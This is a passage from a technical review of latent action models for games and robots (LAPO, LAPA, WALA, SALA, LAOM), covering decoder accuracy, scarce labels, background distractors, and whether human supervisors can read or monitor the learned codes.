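In the offline version, the agent did not practise at all. The latent policy stayed frozen, and the decoder learned only from a small set of transitions labelled with the button the expert pressed. With fewer than 256 of these transitions, the agent matched one that had practised from scratch for 4 million steps, though that agent performed at less than half the expert's level.

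Procgen is also an easy case, because its commands are a short list of buttons. Robots usually take continuous commands, and a small labelled set can reduce performance more there. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, tested one latent policy on a simulated walker with distracting backgrounds. It scored 0.81 with a decoder trained on all the labels and 0.36 with one trained on 32 labelled trajectories.

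### Why more labels stop helping

As Schmidt and Jiang added labels, the offline decoder levelled off below the online one. They think this is probably because a code's meaning depends on the state of the game. The offline decoder receives only the code, so if one code stands for different buttons in different states, the decoder can't distinguish them.

In an invented example, a platform game has a code that means "the character goes up the screen". In 80% of the states where this code occurs, the expert pressed "jump". In the other 20%, the character was on a ladder and the expert pressed "climb". A decoder that doesn't receive the state as input has to output the same action in both cases, so its best choice is "jump", which is right 80% of the time.

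If this decoder picks the most common button among its labels for the code, it is right 68% of the time on average with one label (0.8² + 0.2²), because that label might come from a ladder. Its accuracy rises to about 77% with five labels and 80% with a million, and more labels can't raise it further. A decoder that draws a button at random from its labelled examples, as Genie's dictionary does, would average 68% however many examples it had.

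The plots of LAPO's codes partly support this explanation. Schmidt and Jiang projected the codes onto a flat map, so that similar codes land near each other, and coloured each point by the button the expert had pressed. In seven games, including Maze, Miner and BigFish, the codes formed tidy clusters that matched the buttons. In five others, including CoinRun, Jumper and Ninja, the map was more fragmented.

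Those five games mostly show only the area around the character, so each movement reveals new scenery. The researchers suspect that the code has to describe this scenery as well as the movement, because the forward model needs both to predict the next frame. Genie's eight codes can hold little information about scenery, which may be why a dictionary built from 200 labels was enough for it in CoinRun.

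When the researchers trained LAPO without rounding the codes to a codebook, each button in BigFish produced four clusters, probably because the same button has different effects in different parts of the game. This shows that the codes depend on the state, but it doesn't limit how accurate a decoder can be, because the decoder can learn that four clusters all mean "left" if it has labels from each of them. Accuracy is limited when one cluster covers two buttons.

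Accuracy figures are better evidence of how readable the codes are than a two-dimensional map of 128-number vectors, which can mislead. *LAOF* (2025) tested LAPO's codes on four Procgen games. The true action could be identified from the codes 81% of the time in the best game, 72% and 40% in two others, and 27% in the worst. Codes that look readable in one game may therefore be nearly unreadable in another.

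Delayed effects cause a separate error. Schmidt and Jiang point out that the latent policy models the visible effects of an action, not the action itself. If an effect appears late, the inverse model places the action too late as well. Suppose a car visibly slows half a second after the driver presses the brake pedal. A policy trained on that video would learn to press the pedal half a second later than the driver did, so the car would also slow half a second later than it did in the video. Schmidt and Jiang expect most actions to cause some visible change at once, and they suggest that models that consider more frames could partly fix the problem. Their expectation is reasonable for video games, but probably less so for heavy machinery.

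### Giving the decoder the state

The obvious remedy is to give the decoder the current camera image as well as the code. Schmidt and Jiang did not test this, but Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on their method, LAPIS, in *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*. They trained decoders with and without the image on the same fixed set of codes, varying the share of recordings that came with real commands. The tasks, all simulated, were moving a cube with a robot arm, using the arm in a scene with a drawer and a window, and walking a four-legged robot through a maze.

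| Task | Decoder receives | Success with 1% of labels | Success with 5% | Success with 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | code only | 50% | 62% | 54% |
| Cube | code and image | 46% | 55% | 74% |
| Scene | code only | 24% | 29% | 25% |
| Scene | code and image | 16% | 20% | 38% |
| Maze | code only | 44% | 49% | 48% |
| Maze | code and image | 38% | 27% | 52% |

With all the labels, the decoder that received the image did better on every task. With 5% or 1% of them, the code-only decoder did better on every task, although some of the gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs. The code-only decoder gained almost nothing from a hundredfold increase in labels, which fits Schmidt and Jiang's explanation of the plateau. But removing the plateau takes many labels, and learning from video was meant to avoid needing them.

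As with Lin and colleagues' action head, adding the image to the decoder's input means a supervisor can no longer look up the command from the code alone. A code-only decoder allows that lookup, but some of the commands it gives will be wrong.

A better decoder doesn't help if the robot can't do what the code describes. Ki and colleagues took codes that the simulated arm could carry out from one state, then searched for commands that would produce the same code from another state. In 73% of these transfers, even the closest result missed by more than their error threshold. A larger search came closer, but its average error was still above the threshold. They note that a failed search doesn't prove that no such command exists. If none exists, the decoder outputs a command anyway, and the arm does something other than what the code describes.

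They also measured how often this happens when a policy chooses the codes. At each step they executed the decoded commands in the simulator, inferred a code from the resulting frames and compared it with the code the policy chose. They set the pass mark so that 5% of codes from recorded data failed. Of the codes the LAPIS policy chose, 5.8% failed on the cube task and 12.6% in the scene. For a policy trained directly to maximise predicted value, 24.0% failed in the scene. A supervisor who interpreted a failed code correctly would still be wrong about what the arm did, and optimising hard for reward seems to make such codes more common.

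Conversely, different commands can look alike on screen, as in *CLAW*. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) compares this to squaring a number, where the answer 1 could have come from 1 or −1. Video alone therefore cannot, in general, identify the true action. In the LAPIS simulations, Ki and colleagues found at least two substantially different command sequences for 95% of the outcomes they sampled. The decoder outputs one of them depending on its training labels, and the code does not indicate which.

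### Codes that the policy predicts

A decoder often learns from codes that the inverse model inferred after seeing both frames. At run time it receives codes that the policy predicted from the present frame alone. In *ELA*, Hsu and Stone give each case its own measure. Decodability is how accurately the decoder recovers the real command from an inferred code, and modelability is how accurately it does so from a predicted one:

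decodability error = average of ‖d(IDM(o, o′)) − a‖²

modelability error = average of ‖d(π(o)) − a‖²

Here a is the recorded command, and a lower error is better. Hsu and Stone treat the decodability error as a lower bound on the modelability error, because a predicted code only approximates the inferred one.

ELA trains the inverse model, the policy and the decoder together, so that the codes suit both the policy and the decoder. Simply adding up the losses makes the codes collapse, because the policy's loss is lower for codes that are easy to predict, and a code that never changes would be perfectly predictable but useless. ELA avoids this by updating the codes and the policy in turn, and by aligning both with the features of a frozen vision model.

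Without the alignment, the codes still decoded well on real robot recordings, but the policy predicted them less well, and success on a subset of the real tasks fell from 83% to 45%. The two measures need to be separate because a developer who tested the decoder only on inferred codes would probably have missed the problem. With the alignment, ELA succeeded in 70% of trials across five tasks, using ten labelled robot demonstrations and 40 human videos for each task. A policy trained on the labelled demonstrations alone succeeded in 48%. ELA did no better than that policy at opening an oven door, which requires very precise control.

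Averaging is one reason predicted codes differ from inferred ones. Suppose an expert at a fork goes left half the time and right the other half. A policy trained with a squared-error loss learns to output the average of the two codes, which may mean neither "left" nor "right". Ki and colleagues found the same problem when they moved gradually between two achievable codes in the same state, as the codes in between had errors above their threshold.

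*LAFP* (Lyu, Bu and colleagues, 2026) compared decoders trained on the policy's own codes with decoders trained on inferred codes across all 16 Procgen games. Each game had about 260,000 labelled transitions, so labels were not scarce. A policy that averages plausible codes succeeded in 53.9% of episodes with a decoder trained on its own codes, and in 44.6% with one trained on inferred codes. Using inferred codes cut its success from 83.2% to 12.2% in Heist and from 31.8% to 0.2% in Miner, but did no harm in CoinRun. A policy that samples one plausible code instead of averaging succeeded in 62.6% of episodes with either decoder.

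The same mismatch could affect hand-labelled codes. If people label codes by watching clips that the inverse model has sorted, their labels describe inferred codes, but an averaging policy may output codes that fall between the labelled groups.

LAPO+, introduced in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (Morin, Byeon and colleagues, 2026), avoids the mismatch by decoding earlier. It fits the decoder to inferred codes, uses it to label all the video with real buttons, and then trains an ordinary policy on those buttons. LAPO+ consistently outperformed LAPO on Procgen, though both tended to underperform when labels were plentiful. Part of the advantage may depend on how LAPO is set up, because Morin and colleagues describe its decoder as learning from the policy's outputs, whereas Schmidt and Jiang describe it as learning from inferred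 codes.

The finished LAPO+ policy outputs button presses, so a supervisor has no latent codes to inspect at run time. But a developer could search the newly labelled video for dangerous commands before any policy learns from it, which is difficult to do with codes. The accuracy of that search would depend on the decoder that supplied the labels.

### Controls missing from the labels

If no labelled example contains a control, the decoder cannot learn which code goes with it. If the labels are independent samples and the expert uses a control in a fraction p of steps, the chance that n labels contain no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

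If a control is used in 1% of steps, there is about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that 200 labelled steps include no example of it. For a control used in 0.1% of steps, the chance is about 82% (0.999²⁰⁰). A 95% chance of getting at least one example takes about 300 labels for the 1% control and about 3,000 for the 0.1% control, and one example is rarely enough to learn from.

This gets worse when a control is split across several clusters, as the buttons were in BigFish without a codebook. If a control used in 1% of steps is spread evenly over four clusters, each cluster has a 61% chance of having no example among 200 labels.

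Real labels are also less varied than independent samples, because they usually come from whole demonstrations. If a control appears in only one demonstration in twenty, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten demonstrations will include it, however many frames each one contains. Jiang and colleagues balanced the classes when they trained their probes on game controls, so that common controls would not dominate, but balancing can't supply examples of a control that is missing from the recordings.

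Dangerous controls are often rare. Suppose one of a robot's codes means "let go", but the labelled set contains no example of letting go in mid-air. The decoder will probably translate that code into whatever command goes with similar codes, so when the policy chooses to release an object, the robot may keep holding it or make some other movement. A supervisor also can't tell from the labels which code to watch. If the developers later let the robot practise for reward, as in LAPO's online version, it could learn to release objects through a code that nobody has identified as dangerous.

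Overall scores are unlikely to reveal the problem, as with Genie in CoinRun, and an average can hide a failure even in a control that isn't rare. Ki and colleagues tested how well a small network could recover the robot's commands from their codes on the cube tasks, and the network explained 74% to 81% of the overall variation. For one of the five controls, which appears from their listed order to be gripper rotation, R² was between −0.10 and 0.19. A value below zero means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. The network recovered the opening and closing of the gripper well, with an R² of 0.81 to 0.84, although grasping has been a weak point for other systems.

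A developer can avoid some of this by choosing what to label. Recording each dangerous control twenty times, in different states, would use only a small part of a 200-label budget and would guarantee that the decoder has examples of it. The recordings would help only if the codes distinguish that control from safe ones, and a model trained on video of experts who never make the dangerous movement may have no separate code for it.

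## LAPA: naming a robot's codes, and dropping them before deployment

LAPO's agent chooses a code at every step, so a supervisor can inspect the codes while the agent plays. LAPA, a 2024 robot model, learns its codes in much the same way, and its developers could describe some of them in plain words, such as "down and left". But they removed the part of the model that outputs codes before the robot attempted any tasks.

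### Three stages of training

In *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024) pretrain a robot model on video with no recorded commands. Their inverse model takes two frames, 0.6 seconds apart in robot video and 2.4 seconds apart in human video, where they found less movement between frames. It turns each frame into vectors, subtracts the earlier ones from the later ones, and matches the difference to a codebook of eight entries. The result is four tokens, such as [1,1,3,2], which allow 4,096 different codes, or at most 12 bits.

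In the second stage, the inverse model labels the video with codes, and a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters learns to predict them from the current frame and an instruction. A small output layer, the latent action head, produces the four tokens. This stage took 272 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenVLA, an open robot model pretrained on 970,000 demonstrations with recorded commands, took 21,500 hours on the slower A100. Ye and colleagues think part of the saving comes from the codes being coarse, because OpenVLA has to choose among 256⁷ (about 72 million billion) possible commands.

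The third stage teaches the model to control a particular robot. LAPA discards the latent action head, attaches a new one that outputs small gripper movements, and trains it on 150 labelled trajectories for each of three tasks. This training also updates the whole language model, leaving only the vision encoder fixed.

### Naming codes by decoding them

To find out what a code means, Ye and colleagues give the forward model a camera image and the code, then look at the image it predicts. If the arm is lower and further left in the prediction, the code means "down and left".

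The simplest case is Language Table, a benchmark in which a robot pushes blocks around a flat surface. The researchers trained a version with a single token that can take only eight codes, and named all of them: left and forward, left and back, right and back, slightly right, right, back, forward, and no movement. The robot's recorded two-dimensional commands also clustered by code, so the names don't rest on the predicted images alone. Three of the codes involve moving right, but none means right and forward, so that movement has to share a code with another.

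The four-token codes came from recordings of many kinds of robot. The code [1,1,3,2] moved the arm down and left, and [3,2,0,1] moved it up a little. The same code produced similar movements for different robots in different surroundings, which Ye and colleagues take as evidence that all the robots share a vocabulary. They show example images but don't count how often a code produces the movement it is named for. They write that each code corresponds to a meaningful action, but they name only a handful of the 4,096. Checking each code for one minute would take a person about 68 hours, with time for only one or two starting images per code.

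Ye and colleagues also trained a model on 220,000 clips of people handling everyday objects. Some of its codes represented camera movement, because the camera moved during filming and the inverse model encodes whatever changes between frames. Both [3,5,2,7] and [5,6,7,6] shifted the view slightly down, while [4,0,0,4] and [2,3,6,6] shifted it right. A robot arm with a fixed camera cannot carry out such a code. Several codes can share one name, so a supervisor who wants to find every code for a movement has to keep looking after finding one. As with a retrained Genie, names don't carry over between models, because a separate codebook was trained on each video collection.

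The forward model can also preview a whole plan. The researchers gave the pretrained model a picture and the instruction "take the broccoli out of the pot". The pretrained model predicted a code, the forward model used it to generate the next picture, and the pretrained model predicted its next code from that picture. In the resulting pictures, the arm reached for the broccoli and moved down to grab it, and the broccoli disappeared as the arm moved away from the pot. Ye and colleagues count this as a success. A supervisor could watch such a preview before the robot moves, but this one doesn't show where the broccoli went.

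### After the code head is gone

LAPA controls the robot with a different model from the one that produced the preview. After the third stage, the model maps the image and instruction directly to a gripper movement and never outputs [1,1,3,2] or any other code. At run time there are therefore no codes to check against a list of named ones, and forbidding a code would not affect the arm. This follows from LAPA's design, though Ye and colleagues were not studying oversight.

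The LAPA paper also tested keeping the latent action head and adding a decoder after it, as in LAPO. Replacing the head worked better, though the paper doesn't report by how much, and it attributes the difference to the size of the model. A later comparison by Bu and colleagues suggests that keeping the codes need not reduce performance.

The names still have some uses. A developer could run the inverse model on the robot's camera recordings and assign a code to each 0.6-second stretch. This would produce a searchable log of movements, but only after they happened, so it couldn't prevent them. A developer could also run the old head alongside the new one, but the third stage changes the activations that the old head learned to use, and nothing in that training keeps the two heads in agreement. The old head might output the code for "up" while the arm goes down. Ye and colleagues didn't test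 either use.

### What LAPA achieved in 2024, and what has changed

Ye and colleagues tested the finished models on a real Franka robot arm, which had to knock over a named object, cover one with a towel, or put one in a sink. Each model had 54 trials, with unfamiliar objects, new combinations of familiar objects, or new instructions. The score includes partial credit, such as a quarter of a point for reaching the correct object in the sink task. In the table below, Bridge is a collection of recordings from a different arm, and Open-X is a much larger collection from many robots.

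| Model | Pretraining data | Average score | Full successes out of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot pretraining | none | 21.2% | 4 |
| OpenVLA | Bridge, with commands | 30.8% | 7 |
| LAPA's base model | Bridge, with commands | 32.6% | 9 |
| LAPA | Bridge, video only | 36.8% | 12 |
| LAPA | human video only | 34.0% | 11 |
| OpenVLA | Open-X, with commands | 43.9% | 15 |
| LAPA | Open-X, video only | 50.1% | 19 |

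LAPA's lead over OpenVLA on Open-X, 50.1% to 43.9%, comes from four more full successes. LAPA did better in 17 trials, OpenVLA did better in 9, and they tied in 28. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The result is good evidence that LAPA roughly matched OpenVLA without commands in pretraining, but weaker evidence that it was better.

OpenVLA scored higher than LAPA on the sink task (54.2% against 45.8%), even though LAPA reached the correct object more often (83.3% against 66.7%). Most of LAPA's failures came from closing the gripper too early. Ye and colleagues point out that a grasp happens only once or twice in a trajectory, so 150 trajectories may contain too few examples. LAPO's decoder is also limited by having too few examples of rare controls.

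On Language Table, pretraining on recorded commands worked much better than pretraining on codes. With pretraining and testing both in simulation, LAPA succeeded in 62.0% of trials, and the same base model pretrained on recorded commands succeeded in 77.0%. With pretraining on real-robot data and testing in simulation, LAPA succeeded in 33.6% of trials and the model pretrained on commands in 64.8%, against 15.6% with no pretraining, so codes gave a little over a third of the improvement that commands gave. On the Franka arm, codes worked better than commands, as the two Bridge rows for LAPA and its base model show. Ye and colleagues suspect that the model pretrained on commands had overfitted to the other arm's controls. Codes may therefore be most useful when the new robot's commands differ from those in the recordings.

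The result for human video is encouraging, but it probably depends heavily on which tasks the videos contained. Bridge has two recordings of knocking something over, while the human collection has 6,655. On the sink task, where Bridge had more examples, LAPA scored 23.6% after training on human video and 43.1% after training on Bridge.

Newer models have since surpassed these results. Lin and colleagues list published scores on the LIBERO benchmark of 65.7% for LAPA, 95.2% for UniVLA, and 97.1% for a later way of fine-tuning OpenVLA. These scores come from different papers, so the set-ups may not match exactly. Lin and colleagues' own baseline was already strong without codes, at 93.1%, and training it to predict codes raised its score to 97.1%.

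### Codes that drive the arm

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WALA*, kept latent actions as the only route from the policy to the motors. The policy outputs one vector for each step of the coming movement, and a small network turns these vectors into commands. Three signals shape the vectors in training:

loss = m · L_action + 0.005 · L_match + 0.5 · L_predict

L_action compares the decoded commands with the recorded ones. The factor m is 1 where recorded commands exist and 0 for plain video. L_match pulls the vectors towards the codes that a frozen inverse model infers from the video. L_predict measures how well a forward model can use the vectors to predict changes in the scene's contents and depth.

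WALA succeeded in 75.2% of trials on RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, compared with 54.2% for the same policy trained on commands alone. Liu and colleagues also tested a version whose action head could use everything the vision-language model outputs, which reached 73.3%. Passing all the information through the latent actions therefore did not reduce performance. This helps oversight, because a supervisor then has only one channel to inspect.

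They also tested whether the forward model uses the latent actions. They froze the trained policy and forward model, then replaced the latent actions in 240 recorded clips while keeping the present image the same. The table gives the average prediction loss.

| Latent actions given to the forward model | Prediction loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.139 | none |
| All zeros | 0.391 | 180.7% |
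| From another recording of the same task | 0.404 | 189.9% |
| From a different task | 0.484 | 247.6% |

Both kinds of swap raised the loss in all 240 clips. Swapped latent actions were worse than zeros, because zeros made the forward model predict little movement while swapped ones made it predict the wrong movement. Swapping in latent actions from the same task did not work either, so latent actions describe the particular movement and not just the task.

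The test measures the predicted scene, not the robot's motion. Liu and colleagues swapped the latent actions after a small network had adapted them for the forward model, so the action head never received the replacements. The commands depend on the latent actions, because the action head has no other input. But the forward model and the action head could rely on different parts of the same vectors, in which case a supervisor could see a safe prediction while the arm did something else. A stronger test would replace the vectors earlier, so that both the forward model and the action head received the replacements, then check whether the arm's motion changes in the way the prediction does.

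WALA's latent actions are also hard to name. Each code its inverse model infers contains 32 vectors of 1,024 numbers, while a LAPA code has 12 bits. Liu and colleagues found that clips with similar codes show similar kinds of handling, even with different objects and backgrounds. A supervisor could therefore describe a code by looking up the clips with the most similar codes, but couldn't go through a list of every possible code.

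### Arranging codes by description

*SALA* brings words in while the codes are being learned. In the real-robot experiments, a vision-language model wrote short descriptions of human and robot clips. A text encoder then scored how similar each human clip's description was to each robot clip's. "Grasp a cup", for instance, is closer to "grasp a bottle" than to "place a cup". An extra loss makes the similarities between codes follow the similarities between descriptions:

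L_align = cross-entropy( softmax(description similarity), softmax(code similarity) )

The loss moves only the human codes. The robot codes also have to reproduce recorded commands, so SALA uses them as fixed reference points. When both sets could move, success in simulation with clean scenes fell from 80.2% to 73.5%.

The descriptions made the codes depend more on the action and less on the setting. Across pairs of actions filmed in both plain and cluttered scenes, the median share of variation in the codes explained by the action rose from 0.41 to 0.67, and the share explained by the scene fell from 0.14 to 0.04. This addresses the problem of a code's name holding in one scene and failing in another. The descriptions also raised the robot's success rate in randomised scenes from 36.8% to 48.6%. On a real humanoid, SALA averaged 72.5% over four tasks, compared with 27.5% for the same architecture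 without latent actions, which couldn't learn from the human videos.

SALA's policy doesn't output the descriptions when it runs. A supervisor could still take a code that the policy predicts, find the robot clips with the most similar codes, and read their descriptions. The developers did something close to this with codes inferred from video. For example, a clip of a person sweeping the floor retrieved clips of the robot sweeping trash into a dustpan. They didn't try this with the policy's predictions, which may be less accurate. The names would also be only as good as the automatic descriptions, and a description like "place the cup" doesn't specify how hard the cup lands.

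### The cost of a short list

Each SALA code has eight tokens, and each token is a weighted mixture of 256 codebook entries, so there is no single entry to name or forbid. The developers tried an ordinary codebook, which picks one entry per token, but the alignment loss hardly fell. The method that gave the codes more consistent meanings therefore didn't work with the kind of code that is easiest to list.

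Another drawback is that rounding codes to the codebook can make robot commands harder to recover from them. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to recover recorded commands from the codes of two older models, UniVLA and Moto, before and after rounding. An error of about 1 is no better than always guessing the average command. On the RoboTwin benchmark, rounding raised the error from 0.49 to 0.79 for UniVLA and from 0.47 to 0.54 for Moto. On RoboCasa, the probe on UniVLA's rounded codes had an error of 0.87, barely better than the 0.96 from guessing the average. A supervisor who reads only the rounded code may therefore miss much of what the arm is about to do.

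Yet Lin and colleagues found that discrete codes make better training targets. On LIBERO, a policy trained to predict discrete codes from images succeeded in 97.1% of trials, compared with 94.4% for one trained on continuous codes. The two findings are compatible because a token is probably easier to learn to predict, and Lin and colleagues' action head works from the activations behind the token, so the token doesn't have to hold every detail. Good performance from a policy trained on discrete codes is therefore not evidence that the codes describe its movements well.

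A supervisor may need to be able to read both codes learned from images and codes compressed from commands, since each kind did better on different tasks in Lin and colleagues' comparison. On long LIBERO tasks, image-based codes raised success by 8.4 to 10.8 percentage points and command-based codes by 6.8. In real pick-and-place tests with unfamiliar scenes, the average score was 17 out of 100 with no codes, 50 with command-based codes, and 57 to 70 with image-based ones. On RoboTwin, where many tasks need two arms, command-based codes gained 17.5 points and image-based ones 10 to 13.3.

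### Reading a policy that has no codes

When no code remains, as in LAPA, a supervisor can still examine the numbers inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) did this for OpenVLA and π₀-FAST, which output robot commands directly. Each layer of these models contains fixed vectors, and its neurons determine how much of each vector the layer adds. Häon and colleagues worked out which words each vector makes more likely, then grouped vectors by meaning, such as "slow" or "up". Robot training had dedicated fewer than a quarter of these neurons to predicting commands, and many of the others still represented recognisable concepts.

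They then held selected neurons at a fixed value while the robot worked, to test whether the concepts affect its behaviour. In simulation, activating the "fast" group produced gripper movements 27.7% larger on average than activating the "slow" group. On a real arm, with ten runs for each setting, "low" gave the lowest paths and "slow" the slowest movements, but "high" and "fast" looked much like no intervention. Randomly chosen vectors changed little. These results are stronger evidence than a probe alone, because changing the concept changed the motion. A supervisor could use this method to slow a robot down without retraining it.

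The names can be unreliable, however. Häon and colleagues found that a vector's meaning can shift between models, between tasks and over time, and that one group could mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Their method might work on LAPA, which also has a language model at its core, but they didn't test it there.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, measured only how far through a task the robot is. They recorded the activations of π₀.₅, another robot model, while it processed successful demonstrations, and labelled each moment with the share of the task remaining. They then trained a linear probe to predict that share, ζ, from the activations. While the robot works, the monitor compares the prediction with the share that should remain at step t if the task takes the average time, μ:

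score = ζ − (1 − t/μ)

If a task usually takes 100 steps, half of it should remain at step 50. A probe reading of 0.8 then gives a score of 0.3, which means the robot is behind schedule. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It needs no examples of failure, and it adds little computation because the robot model has already produced the activations.

Bhardwaj and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so the monitor ranks about one failure-success pair in five in the wrong order. The monitor could be useful for calling a person to a stuck robot, but its score contains no information about how the robot is doing the task. If the robot knocks over a glass but still finishes on time, its progress can look normal.

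## Distracting Control Suite: codes that record visible change instead of the agent's action

Some of LAPA's codes describe camera movement, which is exogenous change, meaning change the agent did not cause. LAPO's games and most tabletop robot recordings contain fairly little exogenous change, so they don't test how badly the codes degrade when there is a lot of it, as there often is in ordinary video. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Distracting Control Suite, in which simulated bodies move in front of unrelated video.

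### Four bodies in front of moving video

The four bodies were a running cheetah, a running two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a walking humanoid. In the distracting version, one of 60 videos plays behind the body, the camera shakes, and the body's colours change. Nikulin and colleagues recorded 5,000 expert trajectories of 1,000 steps for each body. They scored each method against a policy trained on all the true commands in the same distracting video. A score of 1 means matching that policy, so a low score reflects poor codes and not just a harder task.

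LAPO did worse than a policy trained only on the few labelled trajectories. Removing LAPO's codebook improved the codes greatly on clean video but hardly at all on distracting video.

Schmidt and Jiang had made the channel narrow so that little except the action would fit. Nikulin and colleagues argue that on distracting video a narrow channel can have the opposite effect. The inverse model has no information about which change is the action, so it fills the channel with whatever lowers the prediction error most. A video playing behind a small figure may change far more pixels than the figure does. Nikulin and colleagues saw no sign that the inverse model was copying the next frame, which the narrow channel was supposed to prevent, and they advise against codebooks for real-world video. If they are right, oversight becomes harder, because a list of codes short enough for a person to check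 is also the kind most likely to record the background.

The paper's own method, LAOM, lets the codes carry more information by dropping the codebook and enlarging each code from 128 numbers to 8,192. This improved the codes 2.5 times, as measured by a linear probe for the true commands. Inferring each code from frames up to ten steps apart, instead of one, doubled the codes' quality. LAOM also predicts compact image features instead of pixels, and keeps this stable by training on randomly shifted, rotated and tilted images. Together, the changes improved the codes eightfold by the same measure, almost to the level of clean video.

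The agent's performance at most doubled, though, and was only slightly better than that of the policy trained on the labelled trajectories alone. The probe measures whether the code contains the command. With 8,192 numbers, the code also describes much of the background, and the latent policy has to learn to predict the whole code.

Using the labels earlier helped most. Nikulin and colleagues had recorded commands to fit the decoder, and they also used them while the codes were being learned, by adding a linear layer to predict the command from the code. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, this improved performance by a factor of about 4.2 on average, to a score of 0.44. It also made short codes workable. Cutting the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16% with this supervision and by 63% without it.

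That 2.5% is 128 trajectories, or 128,000 labelled steps, for each body. LAPO needed a few hundred labelled steps in its games. The labels also came from the same body as the video. When the researchers learned codes from three of the bodies and took labels only from the fourth, supervision still helped, but the result was no better than training on the labels alone. Internet video is closer to the second case, because nobody can recover the commands behind it. The researchers also tuned LAOM's settings against the true commands, which a developer with unlabelled video could not do.

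### Why the largest change fills the code

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked out when a code keeps the action and when it keeps the background. They replaced the neural networks with matrices, which makes it possible to calculate the best solution exactly. In their model, the later frame is the earlier frame plus two changes:

o′ = o + q + e

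Here q is the controllable change, which the agent's action causes, and e is the exogenous change. The inverse and forward models are

z = Co + Do′

ô′ = Ao + Bz

Training chooses the matrices A, B, C and D, and the code z has far fewer numbers than o. If neither change is correlated with the earlier frame, one of the best solutions makes A the identity matrix and C equal to −D. The forward model then copies the earlier frame, and the code holds only the difference:

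z = D(o′ − o) = D(q + e)

ô′ − o′ = BD(q + e) − (q + e)

loss = average of ‖(BD − I)(q + e)‖²

The code is too short to hold all of q + e, so it must leave some of it out. Minimising this loss is the same as performing principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, keeps as many as fit in the code, and discards the rest. The remaining loss is the total variance in the discarded directions. The loss depends only on the sum of q and e, so training does not favour the agent's part.

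Suppose, for example, that two frames differ in only two numbers. The agent changes one by a, which has variance 1, and the background independently changes the other by b. The code is a single number. If it holds a, the forward model can't predict the background change, so the loss is the variance of b. If it holds b, the loss is the variance of a, which is 1.

| Variance of the background | Loss if the code holds the action | Loss if the code holds the background | What the trained code holds |
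|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | the background |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | the action |

A blend of a and b does worse than the better of the two. With a background variance of 4, the code is therefore b alone, which contains no information about a, so no decoder can do better than output the average command every time, however many labels it has. With a background variance of 0.25, the code is a, perhaps multiplied by a constant that a decoder can learn from a few labels. The code switches abruptly from a to b once the background varies even slightly more than the agent.

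Zhang and colleagues simulated the same two variances with eight numbers for the action and eight for the background motion. At a variance of 0.25, lengthening the code made it pick up the action before the background, and a code of eight numbers worked best. At a variance of 4, it picked up the background first, and no code length kept the action while excluding the background. This fits LAOM's results. A longer code can hold both, so a probe can recover the action from it, but the policy then has to predict the background too.

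Random grain from a camera sensor is much less harmful than a person walking past, who adds a lot of variance in a few directions. Grain adds about the same variance in every direction, so the agent's movements still stand out. The simulated codes worked well even when the grain was half as strong as the signal.

Skilled demonstrators cause a different problem. If the demonstrator's action follows predictably from what is on screen, the forward model can predict its effect from the earlier frame without using the code. The code then carries only the unpredictable part of the behaviour. In the simulation, the more predictable the demonstrator was, the less the code contained about the action. If a robot in the videos always lifts its arm after closing the gripper, the code may contain little about the lift, so a supervisor who monitors codes could miss a lift that is dangerous this time. Zhang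 and colleagues recommend collecting more varied, exploratory behaviour, but a robot that explores is harder to keep safe during recording.

Real models are nonlinear, and many use codebooks, which Zhang and colleagues did not analyse. Their result is best read as an explanation of what training tends to make the codes record, and LAOM's experiments are consistent with it.

### Background that leaks in from the next frame

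In May 2026, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, extended the analysis to explain why several common remedies work. They split the state of the world into a part s that the agent controls and a part ξ that it doesn't:

next s depends on s and the action a

next ξ depends only on ξ

The forward model gets the current background from the earlier frame, but it can get anything new in the next background only through the code. Lee and colleagues prove for the linear model that, if the next background varies enough, a code that ignores it never gives the lowest possible loss, so training always rewards some leakage of the background into the code.

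They tested LAPA for this leakage using robot recordings in which another group had replaced the robot with a simulated one of a different type making the same movement. They gave the inverse model an earlier frame with the original robot and a later frame with the replacement, then gave the forward model the resulting code and the original earlier frame. If the code described only the movement, the forward model should have predicted a frame of the original robot after moving. Its prediction looked more like the replacement robot. A LAPA code therefore seems to carry some information about what the next frame looks like, even though it is far too short to store the frame.

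Lee and colleagues then divide the strength of the exogenous change into two factors:

average ‖e‖² = (chance that the background changes) × (average squared effect on o when it does)

Developers usually can't control how often backgrounds change, but they can reduce the effect on o by choosing image features that respond less to the background. DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, produces features that tend to follow objects, and codes learned from these features contained less information about the background than codes learned from pixels.

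Another remedy needs the same movement recorded against two different backgrounds. The inverse model infers the code from one version, and the forward model uses it to predict the other. In the two-number example, suppose the backgrounds are independent and each has variance 4. A code that holds the first version's background doesn't help predict the second, so the loss is 5, while a code that holds the action reduces the loss to 4. Training now keeps the action, even though the background varies four times as much.

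The remaining remedy trains the code to predict a target that barely depends on the background, such as the recorded command. Let z and z̃ be the codes for the same movement against two backgrounds, W the linear layer that predicts the target, L its average squared error, and η the most that the target can differ between backgrounds. Then

average of ‖W(z − z̃)‖² ≤ 6L + 3η

A recorded command does not depend on what is behind the robot, so η is zero, and a small prediction error forces the two codes to agree, but only in the part that W uses. If the code has more numbers than the command, the rest of the code can still hold information about the background, so a supervisor would do better to examine the predicted command than the whole code.

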